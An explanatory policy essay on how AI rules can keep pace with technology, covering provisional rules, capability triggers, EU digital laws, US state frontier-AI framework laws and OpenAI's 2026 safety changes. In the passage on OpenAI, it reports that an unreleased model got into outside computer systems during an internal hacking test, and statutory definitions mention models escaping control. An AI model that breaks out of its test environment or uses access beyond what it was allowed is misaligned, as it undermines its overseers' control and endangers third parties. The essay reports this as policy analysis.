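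The tobacco comparison is about motives and has little bearing on whether a particular AI rule is a good idea. The paper is more useful where it separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about their work. In food law, ingredient bans are substantive rules and nutrition labels are process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, and that such rules need careful cost-benefit analysis. But they think thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If a compute threshold for registering models is set too low, some companies fill in forms that officials never meant for them, but the government finds out who is building what. The paper lists fifteen process measures, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

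This also weakens the argument for waiting until officials know more, because without reporting duties they learn mainly what developers choose to publish. The hypothetical duty to test models for hacking ability is also a process rule, but at $3 million per developer it costs much more than a registration form. That seems to call for a short analysis, and a break-even calculation would probably be enough. The paper argues against requiring proof, but American guidance on impact analysis does not require it.

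### A formula for delay

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule's fit to the technology halves every *h* months. If officials spend *d* months analysing a draft instead of adopting it immediately, its fit falls to 2^(−d/h) of its original level. The analysis must then improve the draft by a factor of 2^(d/h) for the rule to start out as good as it would have been without the delay. With a six-month delay and an *h* of 12 months, the factor is 2^(6/12), or about 1.41, so the rule must get about 41% better. If *h* is ten years, the factor is 2^(6/120), and an improvement of about 3.5% is enough.

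| Extra delay | Fit halves every 12 months | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 41% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 100% | 26% | 7% |
| 24 months | 300% | 59% | 15% |

The same formula gives the longest delay that a given improvement can justify. In Graham and Noe's example, White House review makes a rule 10% better. That improvement justifies at most sixteen and a half months of delay if *h* is ten years, but only about seven weeks if *h* is one year. Nobody has measured *h* for an AI rule, and it is probably much shorter for a rule that requires a named test than for a duty to report accidents.

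The formula compares the two rules on their first days, so it leaves out the harm done during the months with no rule. A late rule that starts out as good makes up for those months only if it stays in force that much longer. Suppose Congress will replace either rule on the same date, three years from now. The slower rule then has 30 months to work instead of 36. Adding up each rule's fit over its life raises the improvement the slower rule needs from 41% to 50% when *h* is 12 months, and from 3.5% to 22% when *h* is ten years. So even where technology changes slowly, delay does more harm than the simple formula suggests. An irreversible accident during the gap would add a loss that a better rule could not make up for later.

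The formula also leaves out factors that favour analysis. It omits the cost of fixing a hasty rule, which can include a second rulemaking, a second round of litigation and testing facilities that developers built for the wrong test. It assumes that officials learn nothing new during the delay, although they could update the draft as they go. It also assumes that the quick rule does more good than harm. If it doesn't, people lose nothing from the delay.

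### The defenders' reply

Defenders of analysis can argue that if agencies hate reopening their rules, as McGarity's evidence suggests, a mistake in a rushed rule could last for years, so it makes sense to look for mistakes first. McLaughlin and Williams, of the free-market Mercatus Center, write that the US has no working, systematic process for finding obsolete or badly performing rules, and that presidents' efforts to review old rules have barely changed the existing body of rules. McGarity instead wants a lighter procedure, so that agencies can correct their rules more easily. Both sides may exaggerate how hard it is to change rules. *Dynamic Rulemaking* counted 462 revisions to 183 rules at three agencies, and found that agencies often revise voluntarily, partly under pressure from the groups they regulate.

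Defenders also question whether analysis causes the delay. Cary Coglianese, writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objected in 2012 that the ossification argument rested largely on case studies. When a rule that went through White House review takes eight years, the delay may come from the review or from a political fight that would have happened anyway.

Their most practical answer is that agencies can analyze a rule while drafting it. In the early 2000s EPA involved OMB from the start of its work on a rule for off-road diesel engines, and the two prepared the analysis together. EPA estimated benefits of about $80 billion a year against costs of about $2 billion, and OMB supported the rule, which EPA completed in 2004. In the formula, *d* counts only the months that analysis adds, so doing the two at once could bring it close to zero. But EPA could put a dollar value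 on most of what mattered about diesel fumes, including some 12,000 early deaths a year. Officials writing the hacking rule would have no such figure, even if they started the analysis early.

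## The case for provisional rules that are built to be revised

Advocates of provisional rules would let officials adopt a rule before they can quantify its benefits. They expect the first version to contain some mistakes, and think a government will find them sooner by applying the rule and observing the results than by spending another year forecasting its effects.

### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for planned adaptation. Officials must commit in advance to re-examining an existing rule, and someone must make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. An agency that scraps a batch of old rules without studying them does not qualify. The US road-safety agency did not qualify either. It published a series of studies on how well its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that it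 had adjusted as a result. McCray and colleagues looked at 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found five that met both conditions.

The best-developed example is the air-quality standard for particulate matter (soot, dust and other airborne particles). EPA has often been late with its five-yearly reviews, but Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform them, and the research changed the rule. EPA first limited the total weight of airborne particles. When studies linked illness to the smaller ones, it moved the limit to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added one for those under 2.5. On the estimates McCray and colleagues cite, particle controls produced roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation, so it mattered that EPA was measuring the right thing. A compute threshold may also need a change in what it measures, since raising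 or lowering the number won't help much if compute is the wrong thing to count.

The air safety programme does not follow a timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, and the relevant authorities have adopted over 80% of the more than 10,000 recommendations it has made across all forms of transport. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide how to act on it.

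McCray and colleagues mainly argue that when everyone treats a decision as final, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right, and agencies spend their research money on the next rule. A scheduled review gives researchers a date by which officials will want an answer.

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University use the broader term adaptive regulation. The abstract of Wiener's 2019 Harvard Kennedy School seminar, *Adaptive Regulation*, counts crisis responses, experiments and periodic reviews as forms of it. The abstract also lists design choices, such as how often to review and whether adjustments happen automatically or at an official's discretion. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), they argue for repeated reviews rather than a single look back, partly because repetition would also show officials where their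 forecasts go wrong.

### A two-period example

The following numbers are invented. A rule costs 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it causes 60 of harm in each period without the rule and none in a period with it. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

| Policy | Period one | Period two | Expected total |
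|---|---|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Provisional rule that lapses without a review | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Permanent rule | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then adopt the rule if the technology is dangerous | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Provisional rule, kept after a review only if the technology is dangerous | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The 12 is 20% of 60, and the 2 is 20% of 10. A provisional rule that is actually reviewed is the cheapest policy in the table. If nobody does the review and the rule lapses, it is worse than a permanent rule and only slightly better than no rule.

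The gain therefore depends on how likely the review is and on what happens if it doesn't take place. If the chance of a review is *q*, a rule that stays in force by default has an expected total of 20 − 8*q*, and one that lapses by default has 22 − 10*q*. At an even chance, the totals are 16 and 17. Staying in force is the better default here for any *q* below 1, because the expected harm without the rule (12) is larger than the rule's cost (10). If the chance of danger were only 10%, the expected harm would be 6 and lapsing would be the better default. In principle, then, the choice between a review clause and an expiry clause is fairly simple, because the default should be the outcome officials would want if they learned nothing new.

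Waiting looks good in the table because the example assumes that the government acts promptly on bad news. A legislature that can't be relied on to hold a review probably can't be relied on to pass a new law in time either. If the review and the new law have the same chance *q* of happening, waiting costs 24 − 10*q*, which is always more than either kind of provisional rule. If the government were certain to act after waiting, the rule that stays by default would beat waiting only if the chance of review were above 75%.

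A promise to revise does not make every early rule worthwhile. If the review is certain to happen, a provisional rule beats waiting only if it is worth its cost in the first period alone, which in this example requires a chance of danger above one in six. The example also assumes that developers stop paying when the rule ends. In the earlier case of the $600 million testing facilities, ending the rule would recover nothing because nobody could resell them. Provisional rules suit duties whose main cost is staff time, computing or paperwork, because that spending can stop when the rule does.

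### Experiments and sandboxes

Review and expiry clauses both work by date, but governments can also limit whom a rule covers while they learn how well it works. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes laws that expire from experimental laws, which a government applies to a limited group for a limited time and then evaluates, using people outside the group as the baseline. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* similarly suggests that agencies sometimes design a rule so they can test whether it works and easily readjust it. This is difficult for AI because there are so few developers. Officials could require tests from six of the 12 developers under the hacking rule and exempt the other six. They would learn something about costs but almost nothing about whether the tests prevent serious attacks, because such attacks are rare and a criminal could use an exempt developer's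 model.

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some duties. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have followed, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act was the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes. A sandbox lets officials see where a rule is unclear or needlessly expensive before they enforce it on everyone. But Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that firms hesitate to join, partly because they fear that an AI sandbox would not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. Sandboxes also suit a diagnostic tool better than a general model, because a supervised trial shows whether the tool works, but officials can learn little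 from it about what people will do with a model after its release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, use the word for something stricter. In their model, a firm develops a technology that may be harmful, and development cannot be undone. The firm knows more about the technology than the regulator does and is more willing to take risks. They find that the regulator should let the firm go ahead untaxed up to a hard limit, and should raise or lower that limit as the regulator's own evidence comes in. Below the limit, a firm that learns something alarming will stop by itself, and the more cautious regulator would have wanted it to stop too. At the limit, the firm has to stop however confident it is. This policy gives the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might privately learn, and it does better than a tax, which an increasingly optimistic firm would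 pay in order to continue.

An AI regulator could apply the idea by capping how many people may use a new model until test results arrive, then adjusting the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the regulator can enforce the cap, which would not be true of open-weight models.

### Triggers

A capability trigger starts, tightens or reopens a duty when a model does something that officials named in advance. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that fixed numerical thresholds are especially likely to go out of date, and a trigger can reopen them without waiting for a scheduled date. Suppose the hacking rule had taken effect in March 2026 with a clause requiring a review within three months of any model completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April, so the review would have been due by July 2026 instead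 of March 2029.

The hard part of a capability trigger is choosing the test. If the test is too easy, the trigger fires immediately and officials spend their time on reviews that find nothing, while a test that is too hard sets off a review only after the danger has arrived. A model might also be dangerous in a way the test does not measure. The trigger therefore needs a fixed date as a backstop, and someone other than the developers has to run the test.

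O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose an automatability trigger, which delays a duty until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They reason that AI agents will increasingly be able to run safety tests, compile reports, watch for incidents and write to regulators, so the price of any given level of safety should fall. The two generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, which makes the proposal more interesting as a compromise.

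O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law would fine anyone who exports certain models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it) without authorisation. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that made a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% likelier to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost, compared with the same person using only the internet. Experts currently do much of this testing by hand, which small firms may not be able to afford, so the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that a suitable automated test exists. The test would have to be available to every covered firm for at most $10,000 per model, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. The figures are placeholders.

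Unlike a compute threshold, which only exempts firms that spend little, the trigger caps costs for every firm. Software companies can also infer from it that a market for compliance tools is coming. Some costs would remain, since AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month delay before release.

The accuracy condition would be very hard to meet, though. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row, because a test that misses 1% would still do that about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Nobody has 300 models known to help novices build pathogens, and creating them would be dangerous. Lawmakers could accept a looser standard, but then the trigger would depend on the Secretary's judgement, and companies would lobby over it.

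O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous abilities might arrive before compliance becomes cheap, in which case the duty would start too late. One fix would be to start the duty when compliance becomes cheap or when models reach a set capability level, whichever comes first. Small firms would then benefit from the delay only while waiting was reasonably safe.

### Duties that produce evidence

All these devices depend on information, and developers hold most of it. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers how California should govern AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). One of its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had called for strong evidence before heavy regulation, a position Casper and colleagues had criticised. The report recommends "evidence-generating policy",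 under which developers would publish information about their safety practices and testing, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that appear after release.

The report also treats simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, so officials don't have to wait for an accident. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value, much as EPA did with particles. Their position is closer to Casper and colleagues' than the earlier dispute suggests.

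The two-period example shows why such duties can be worth adopting early. It assumed that officials learn the truth with or without a rule. Suppose instead that they learn it only from reports the rule requires, and that the chance of danger is 10%. In the first period alone, the rule costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of only 6. Over both periods, doing nothing has an expected cost of 12. Adopting the rule, and keeping it only if the reports show danger, costs 10 in the first period and an expected 1 in the second, for a total of 11, so the information makes up for the early loss. A duty to file reports also usually costs less than a duty to change the product, so the real advantage may be larger.

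### Eight EU laws

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, has studied how much of this machinery the EU built into eight digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He groups 14 criteria under four dimensions and summarises the results in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Network Law Review, 2025).

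| Dimension | Criteria | Findings across the eight laws |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time data; machine-readable reports | About three-quarters require some data collection, two require machine-readable reports, and only the Digital Services Act requires real-time data |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; review dates; whether action is compulsory | Two define indicators, most set reviews every three to five years, and six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that leave room to do nothing |
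| Adaptation | Procedure for changes; which parts the Commission can change itself; how much of the law is open to change; whether changes can loosen as well as tighten | Six allow changes to any part, but only through the full legislative procedure |
| Institutional learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact analysis before changes | In all eight, only the European Commission can start a revision |

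The AI Act does better than most. It requires a yearly review of its lists of banned and high-risk uses and a four-yearly review of matters such as enforcement, and it creates an AI Board that can recommend amendments. The Commission can also amend the annexes by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. But when a technological breakthrough makes the law outdated, the Commission "may" propose a revision and is not required to. Schrepel regards this discretion as decisive, and he thinks even yearly reviews are too slow.

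His best evidence against rules meant to last unchanged is the AI Act's own drafting. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by purpose, such as health care or policing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could be used for nearly anything, so lawmakers added a new chapter on general-purpose models. They could do this only because the Act was still a draft. If they had adopted it a year earlier, a delegated act could not have made such a basic change.

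Schrepel would keep basic principles in the main law and let officials change technical details, such as compute limits, more quickly. He suggests reviewing technical annexes every year, operational provisions every three years and the core of the law every five. Each review would have to end in a proposed change or a reasoned decision to keep the rule. Member states representing 35% of the EU's population could demand a review, and one would also start if a measured indicator crossed a set level.

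However, his timetable would review the core of the AI Act only every five years, so the response to a disruption like the one general-purpose models caused would depend on the separate emergency procedure he also proposes. His 14 criteria measure what a law contains, not whether laws that score well on them stay more accurate.

### Objections

Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules, let alone re-examining old ones. McCray and colleagues add that reversing a decision can look weak, and ask whether it is fair to enforce a rule that might soon disappear. Companies often want stability more than good rules. At a conference, Morgan (2014) described proposing that EPA revisit its standards for underground carbon storage every eight years. An industry group replied, "We need certainty, don't change things on us over time." The group accepted the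 plan once Morgan and his colleagues explained that existing operating licences would stand unless a major risk emerged.

AI developers could get a similar promise for models they have already released. The public would give up less than it does with a storage site that operates for decades, because companies replace their models within months. The exception for major risks would have to work in practice, though, since better software can make an old model much more capable. Schrepel answers the objection by arguing that certainty requires companies to know when and how a rule may change, not that the rule stay the same. Hurwitz and Manne (2023), in *Towards a Theory of Dynamic Regulation*, go further and argue that regulators should build uncertainty into their rules instead of trying to eliminate it. That may be right, but a small firm without lawyers will still find a changing rule harder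 to follow than a fixed one.

If a rule expires in two years, a developer may try to wait it out by litigating or complying as cheaply as possible, in the hope that nobody renews it. Holding back a model is less attractive, because the delay would probably cost a leading developer far more than a $3 million test. Firms might also stop work for show, to persuade the regulator to loosen the rule. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model this fails, because a firm that stops below the limit signals that it has seen something bad, which gives the regulator no reason to loosen it. In practice, a regulator may find it harder to tell caution from a negotiating tactic.

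The evidence used to revise a provisional rule can also overstate its costs. A developer that knows next year's rule depends on this year's compliance costs has a reason to report high costs and little reason to look for cheaper methods. First-year figures also include setup costs, so a reviewer who doesn't adjust for them will overestimate what the rule would cost later.

Every review reopens the argument over a rule, and large companies can afford to lobby each time. McCray and colleagues speculate that this is why public-interest groups, which often complain that rules are too weak, have not campaigned for regular reviews. All five programmes they examined separated assessing the evidence from setting the rule, which helps to some extent. If an independent body first publishes its findings on the evidence, companies can still press the regulator to ignore them, but they have to do so in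 public. An AI regulator could give that job to an institute like AISI, provided the institute did not also write the rule.

**Evidence that the rule suppresses.** A rule that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 20%, and that a dangerous technology without a rule has a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster in any given month. After a year with no rule and no disaster, the chance of danger falls to about 12%, since 0.2 × 0.95^12 is about 0.108, and 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.8) is about 0.12. But if a rule was in force and would have prevented any disaster, the quiet year is no evidence either way, and the chance is still 20%. In the two-period example, the rule is worth keeping for another period if the chance of danger is above one in six, so a reviewer who took the quiet year as evidence of safety would wrongly drop it.

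Koh and Sanguanmoo worry that firms reason the same way. When disasters are rare and extreme, each month without one makes a developer a little more confident, often confident enough to continue when a more cautious regulator with the same information would stop.

A reviewer needs evidence that would still exist if the rule were preventing harm. For the hacking rule, that would include how often the required tests found a dangerous ability and what the developer then did. If the tests were good, a year in which they found nothing would be a reason to reconsider the rule. The Safety Board does something similar when it studies near misses between aircraft as well as crashes.

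The costs of a rule can be just as hard to see, because companies that never started and products that nobody built leave no record. Reviewers can compare countries with stricter and looser rules, or ask founders and investors which projects they abandoned. Founders have an interest in blaming the rule, so reviewers would need to check the answers against what happened where the rule did not apply.

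## The case for general duties whose details are updated outside the law

Officials have to reopen a provisional rule whenever its details go out of date, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence it. Supporters of general duties would avoid this by keeping the details out of the statute, so that a regulator, a standards body or the companies themselves could update them.

The hypothetical hacking rule shows the appeal of general duties. If it had named AISI's network The Last Ones as the required test, legislators would have had to amend it after April 2026, and again in December if they had switched to Zero Energy. A law that required developers to find out whether a model could break into a well-defended company, using tests hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, would have needed no amendment, though someone would still have had to build a new test.

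Passing a statute takes time. California's SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed agreed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers learn about their models' capabilities long before legislators do.

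A broad duty also goes out of date more slowly than a rule that names a particular test, so delaying it by a few months does less harm. A government could therefore take the time to do a proper impact analysis of the duty, and leave the fast-changing details to people who can update them quickly. But nobody may then analyse those details, which account for much of the cost.

### Rules for companies instead of models

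A law with general duties still has to define whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing coverage on a characteristic of the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

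American law already treats banks and insurers largely this way. A bank changes its products constantly, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of its duties depend on the kind of institution it is. Drug regulation starts from the individual drug, which takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI models behave more like financial products than like drugs.

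Training compute is also getting harder to count. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of the computing went into a model's initial training on a large body of text. By 2025, observers thought that later training took 10 to 20%. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing that another model used to write training examples, a run that fails and restarts, or training that continues after release. It is also unclear whether a model should be covered if its own training used little compute but a covered model invented its more efficient design. States could reasonably answer these questions differently. A research budget is probably easier to count, although accountants can disagree about that too.

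A duty on the whole company can also cover dangers that no single model creates. A developer might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its best system, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety controls. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even if each falls below the threshold. If the law requires disclosure at regular intervals and before major decisions, nobody has to decide whether a modified model is a "new" one.

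Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of capability triggers because a developer that takes on new duties when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. This is a good objection if developers do the testing, but a weaker one if an institute like AISI does.

Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, which could cover a company that split its research among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion each. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, such a split would also be easy to spot. The dollar figure will become outdated as research budgets grow, and a mid-sized developer may soon spend $1 billion, but legislators can understand a budget without knowing how models are trained.

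### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Leading developers published frameworks voluntarily before any state required them. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that make large developers write, publish and follow one.

The three laws define the developers they cover in the same way. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large ones need a framework. This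 is a compromise between a compute threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which would use spending instead of revenue. For example, a start-up that spent $3 billion on research and had $100 million in revenue would need no framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
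| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| State's duty to revisit the law | Yearly recommendations on the definitions, from 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 1 January 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 1 January 2029 |

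In all three states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

The statutes define the harm and leave the method to the company. California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. In its own framework, the company chooses the capability thresholds that call for action, the tests and the safeguards. It must review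 the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe its practices "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

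Legislators have been less willing to let anyone else change the definitions. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a legislature can write a definition into a statute or let an agency set it by regulation. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, an amended version of the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required a state body to update a definition by regulation every year. A draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides. Although a Californian company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, only legislators can change the compute threshold, which will probably go out of date before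 the rest of the law.

LawAI reports two worries that support that caution: agencies might stretch their powers beyond what legislators intended, or might lack the knowledge to update definitions well. It suggests predictable reviews and fixed procedures to limit both problems. California has such reviews, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments for the first one until 1 June 2026. The law requires the department to consider whether a developer can know before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favour compute, revenue and spending over any measure of what a model can do.

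The threshold will soon cover more companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue condition should limit the expensive duties to rich firms even if nobody raises the threshold.

### The EU's code of practice

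The EU's AI Act briefly states the duties of companies with the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Legislators left the details to a code of practice and told the European Commission's new AI Office to organise the drafting. Signing is voluntary. Until formal technical standards exist, a company that follows the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

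In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes the code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and helped shape the provisions he defends. The AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

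The EU arrangement has stronger enforcement than the American laws. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU regime also applies to more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

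The code is probably slower to change than a company's framework. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it, and a serious revision would presumably involve many of them again.

### How OpenAI changed its rules in 2026

OpenAI's main safety document is its *Preparedness Framework*, the second version of which dates from April 2025. It sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet SB 53 and the EU code.

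Then an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside computer systems during an internal hacking test. On 18 August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tightened its controls and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for hacking, the first model it had put at that level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a model had to pass one review before staff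 could use it and another before release.

All of this took three months, and the RAISE Act, signed the previous December, had still not taken effect. This is the best evidence for leaving details to companies.

The same episode shows that nobody outside OpenAI has a vote on its safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside it to assess its models and safeguards. The groups have procedures for disputes and for publishing what they find, but OpenAI still sets the rules.

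### Whether companies will weaken their own standards

OpenAI tightened its rules after an embarrassing failure, when the pressure to do so was greatest. A better test of the company's rules would be whether a strict one held back a finished model while a competitor released its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, so a rival that skipped it could do noticeably more with the same chips.

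The American laws allow a company to lower its standards. A framework has to describe how the developer handles ten topics, but no statute specifies how strict the framework must be. A company that is about to break a commitment can apparently amend the framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It can also keep some commitments out of the enforceable document. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could probably drop one of those practices without legal consequence.

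Defenders of this approach can reply that a company can only weaken its rules in public. Rivals, journalists and customers can compare the old and new versions, employees who report dangers have legal protection, and a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine. These checks should deter an obvious weakening, but they will do less to stop a company from loosening a threshold slightly in each version. Illinois's auditors will only partly solve this problem, because they check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and a company with a lenient framework can pass.

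The EU's approach is stronger, since outsiders help to write the code and the Commission decides whether it is adequate, but it is also slower. Companies can update the details fastest, but they also have the most to gain from loosening them, and none of the versions fully solves that problem. A workable compromise might let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but require them to publish a reason and then wait, say, 60 days before a loosening takes effect. None of the three American laws includes such a delay.

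CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives a political reason for the leniency. It found that state bills that matched what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the bills were final. A law that copies industry practice is unlikely to be badly out of date when it takes effect, but it may not change much.

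### Duties that a court can enforce

Companies need to know what a duty requires, and judges need a standard to measure companies' conduct against. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). By then, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

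Framework laws offer a solution because the company defines the specific duty itself. If its framework promises an outside hacking test before each release, a court only has to decide whether the test happened. But this rewards vague writing, because a company can be fined for failing to run a specific test it promised by a set date but can hardly break a promise of "appropriate safeguards". New York's demand for detail, and its office's power to write regulations, may counteract this if the office uses them.

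The other reply is that courts have long applied broad standards. Ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care, and judges and juries decide what that meant in each case, often by looking at what other firms in the trade did. Published frameworks would give them far better evidence of what those firms did. But a court normally decides what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt, which is too late for a developer that wants guidance before releasing a model. SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care to avoid critical harms into Californian law. SB 53 has no such duty, only a remark in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

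### When the law's categories fail

Schrepel objects that broad wording cannot save a law whose basic categories no longer fit, as happened to the AI Act's first draft when general-purpose models spread. Uuk replies that his institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and that the legislative process then closed it. This is a fair defence of European lawmakers, but it mostly supports Schrepel's point, because the legislature had to close the gap. A code of practice could not have created duties that the Act did not contain.

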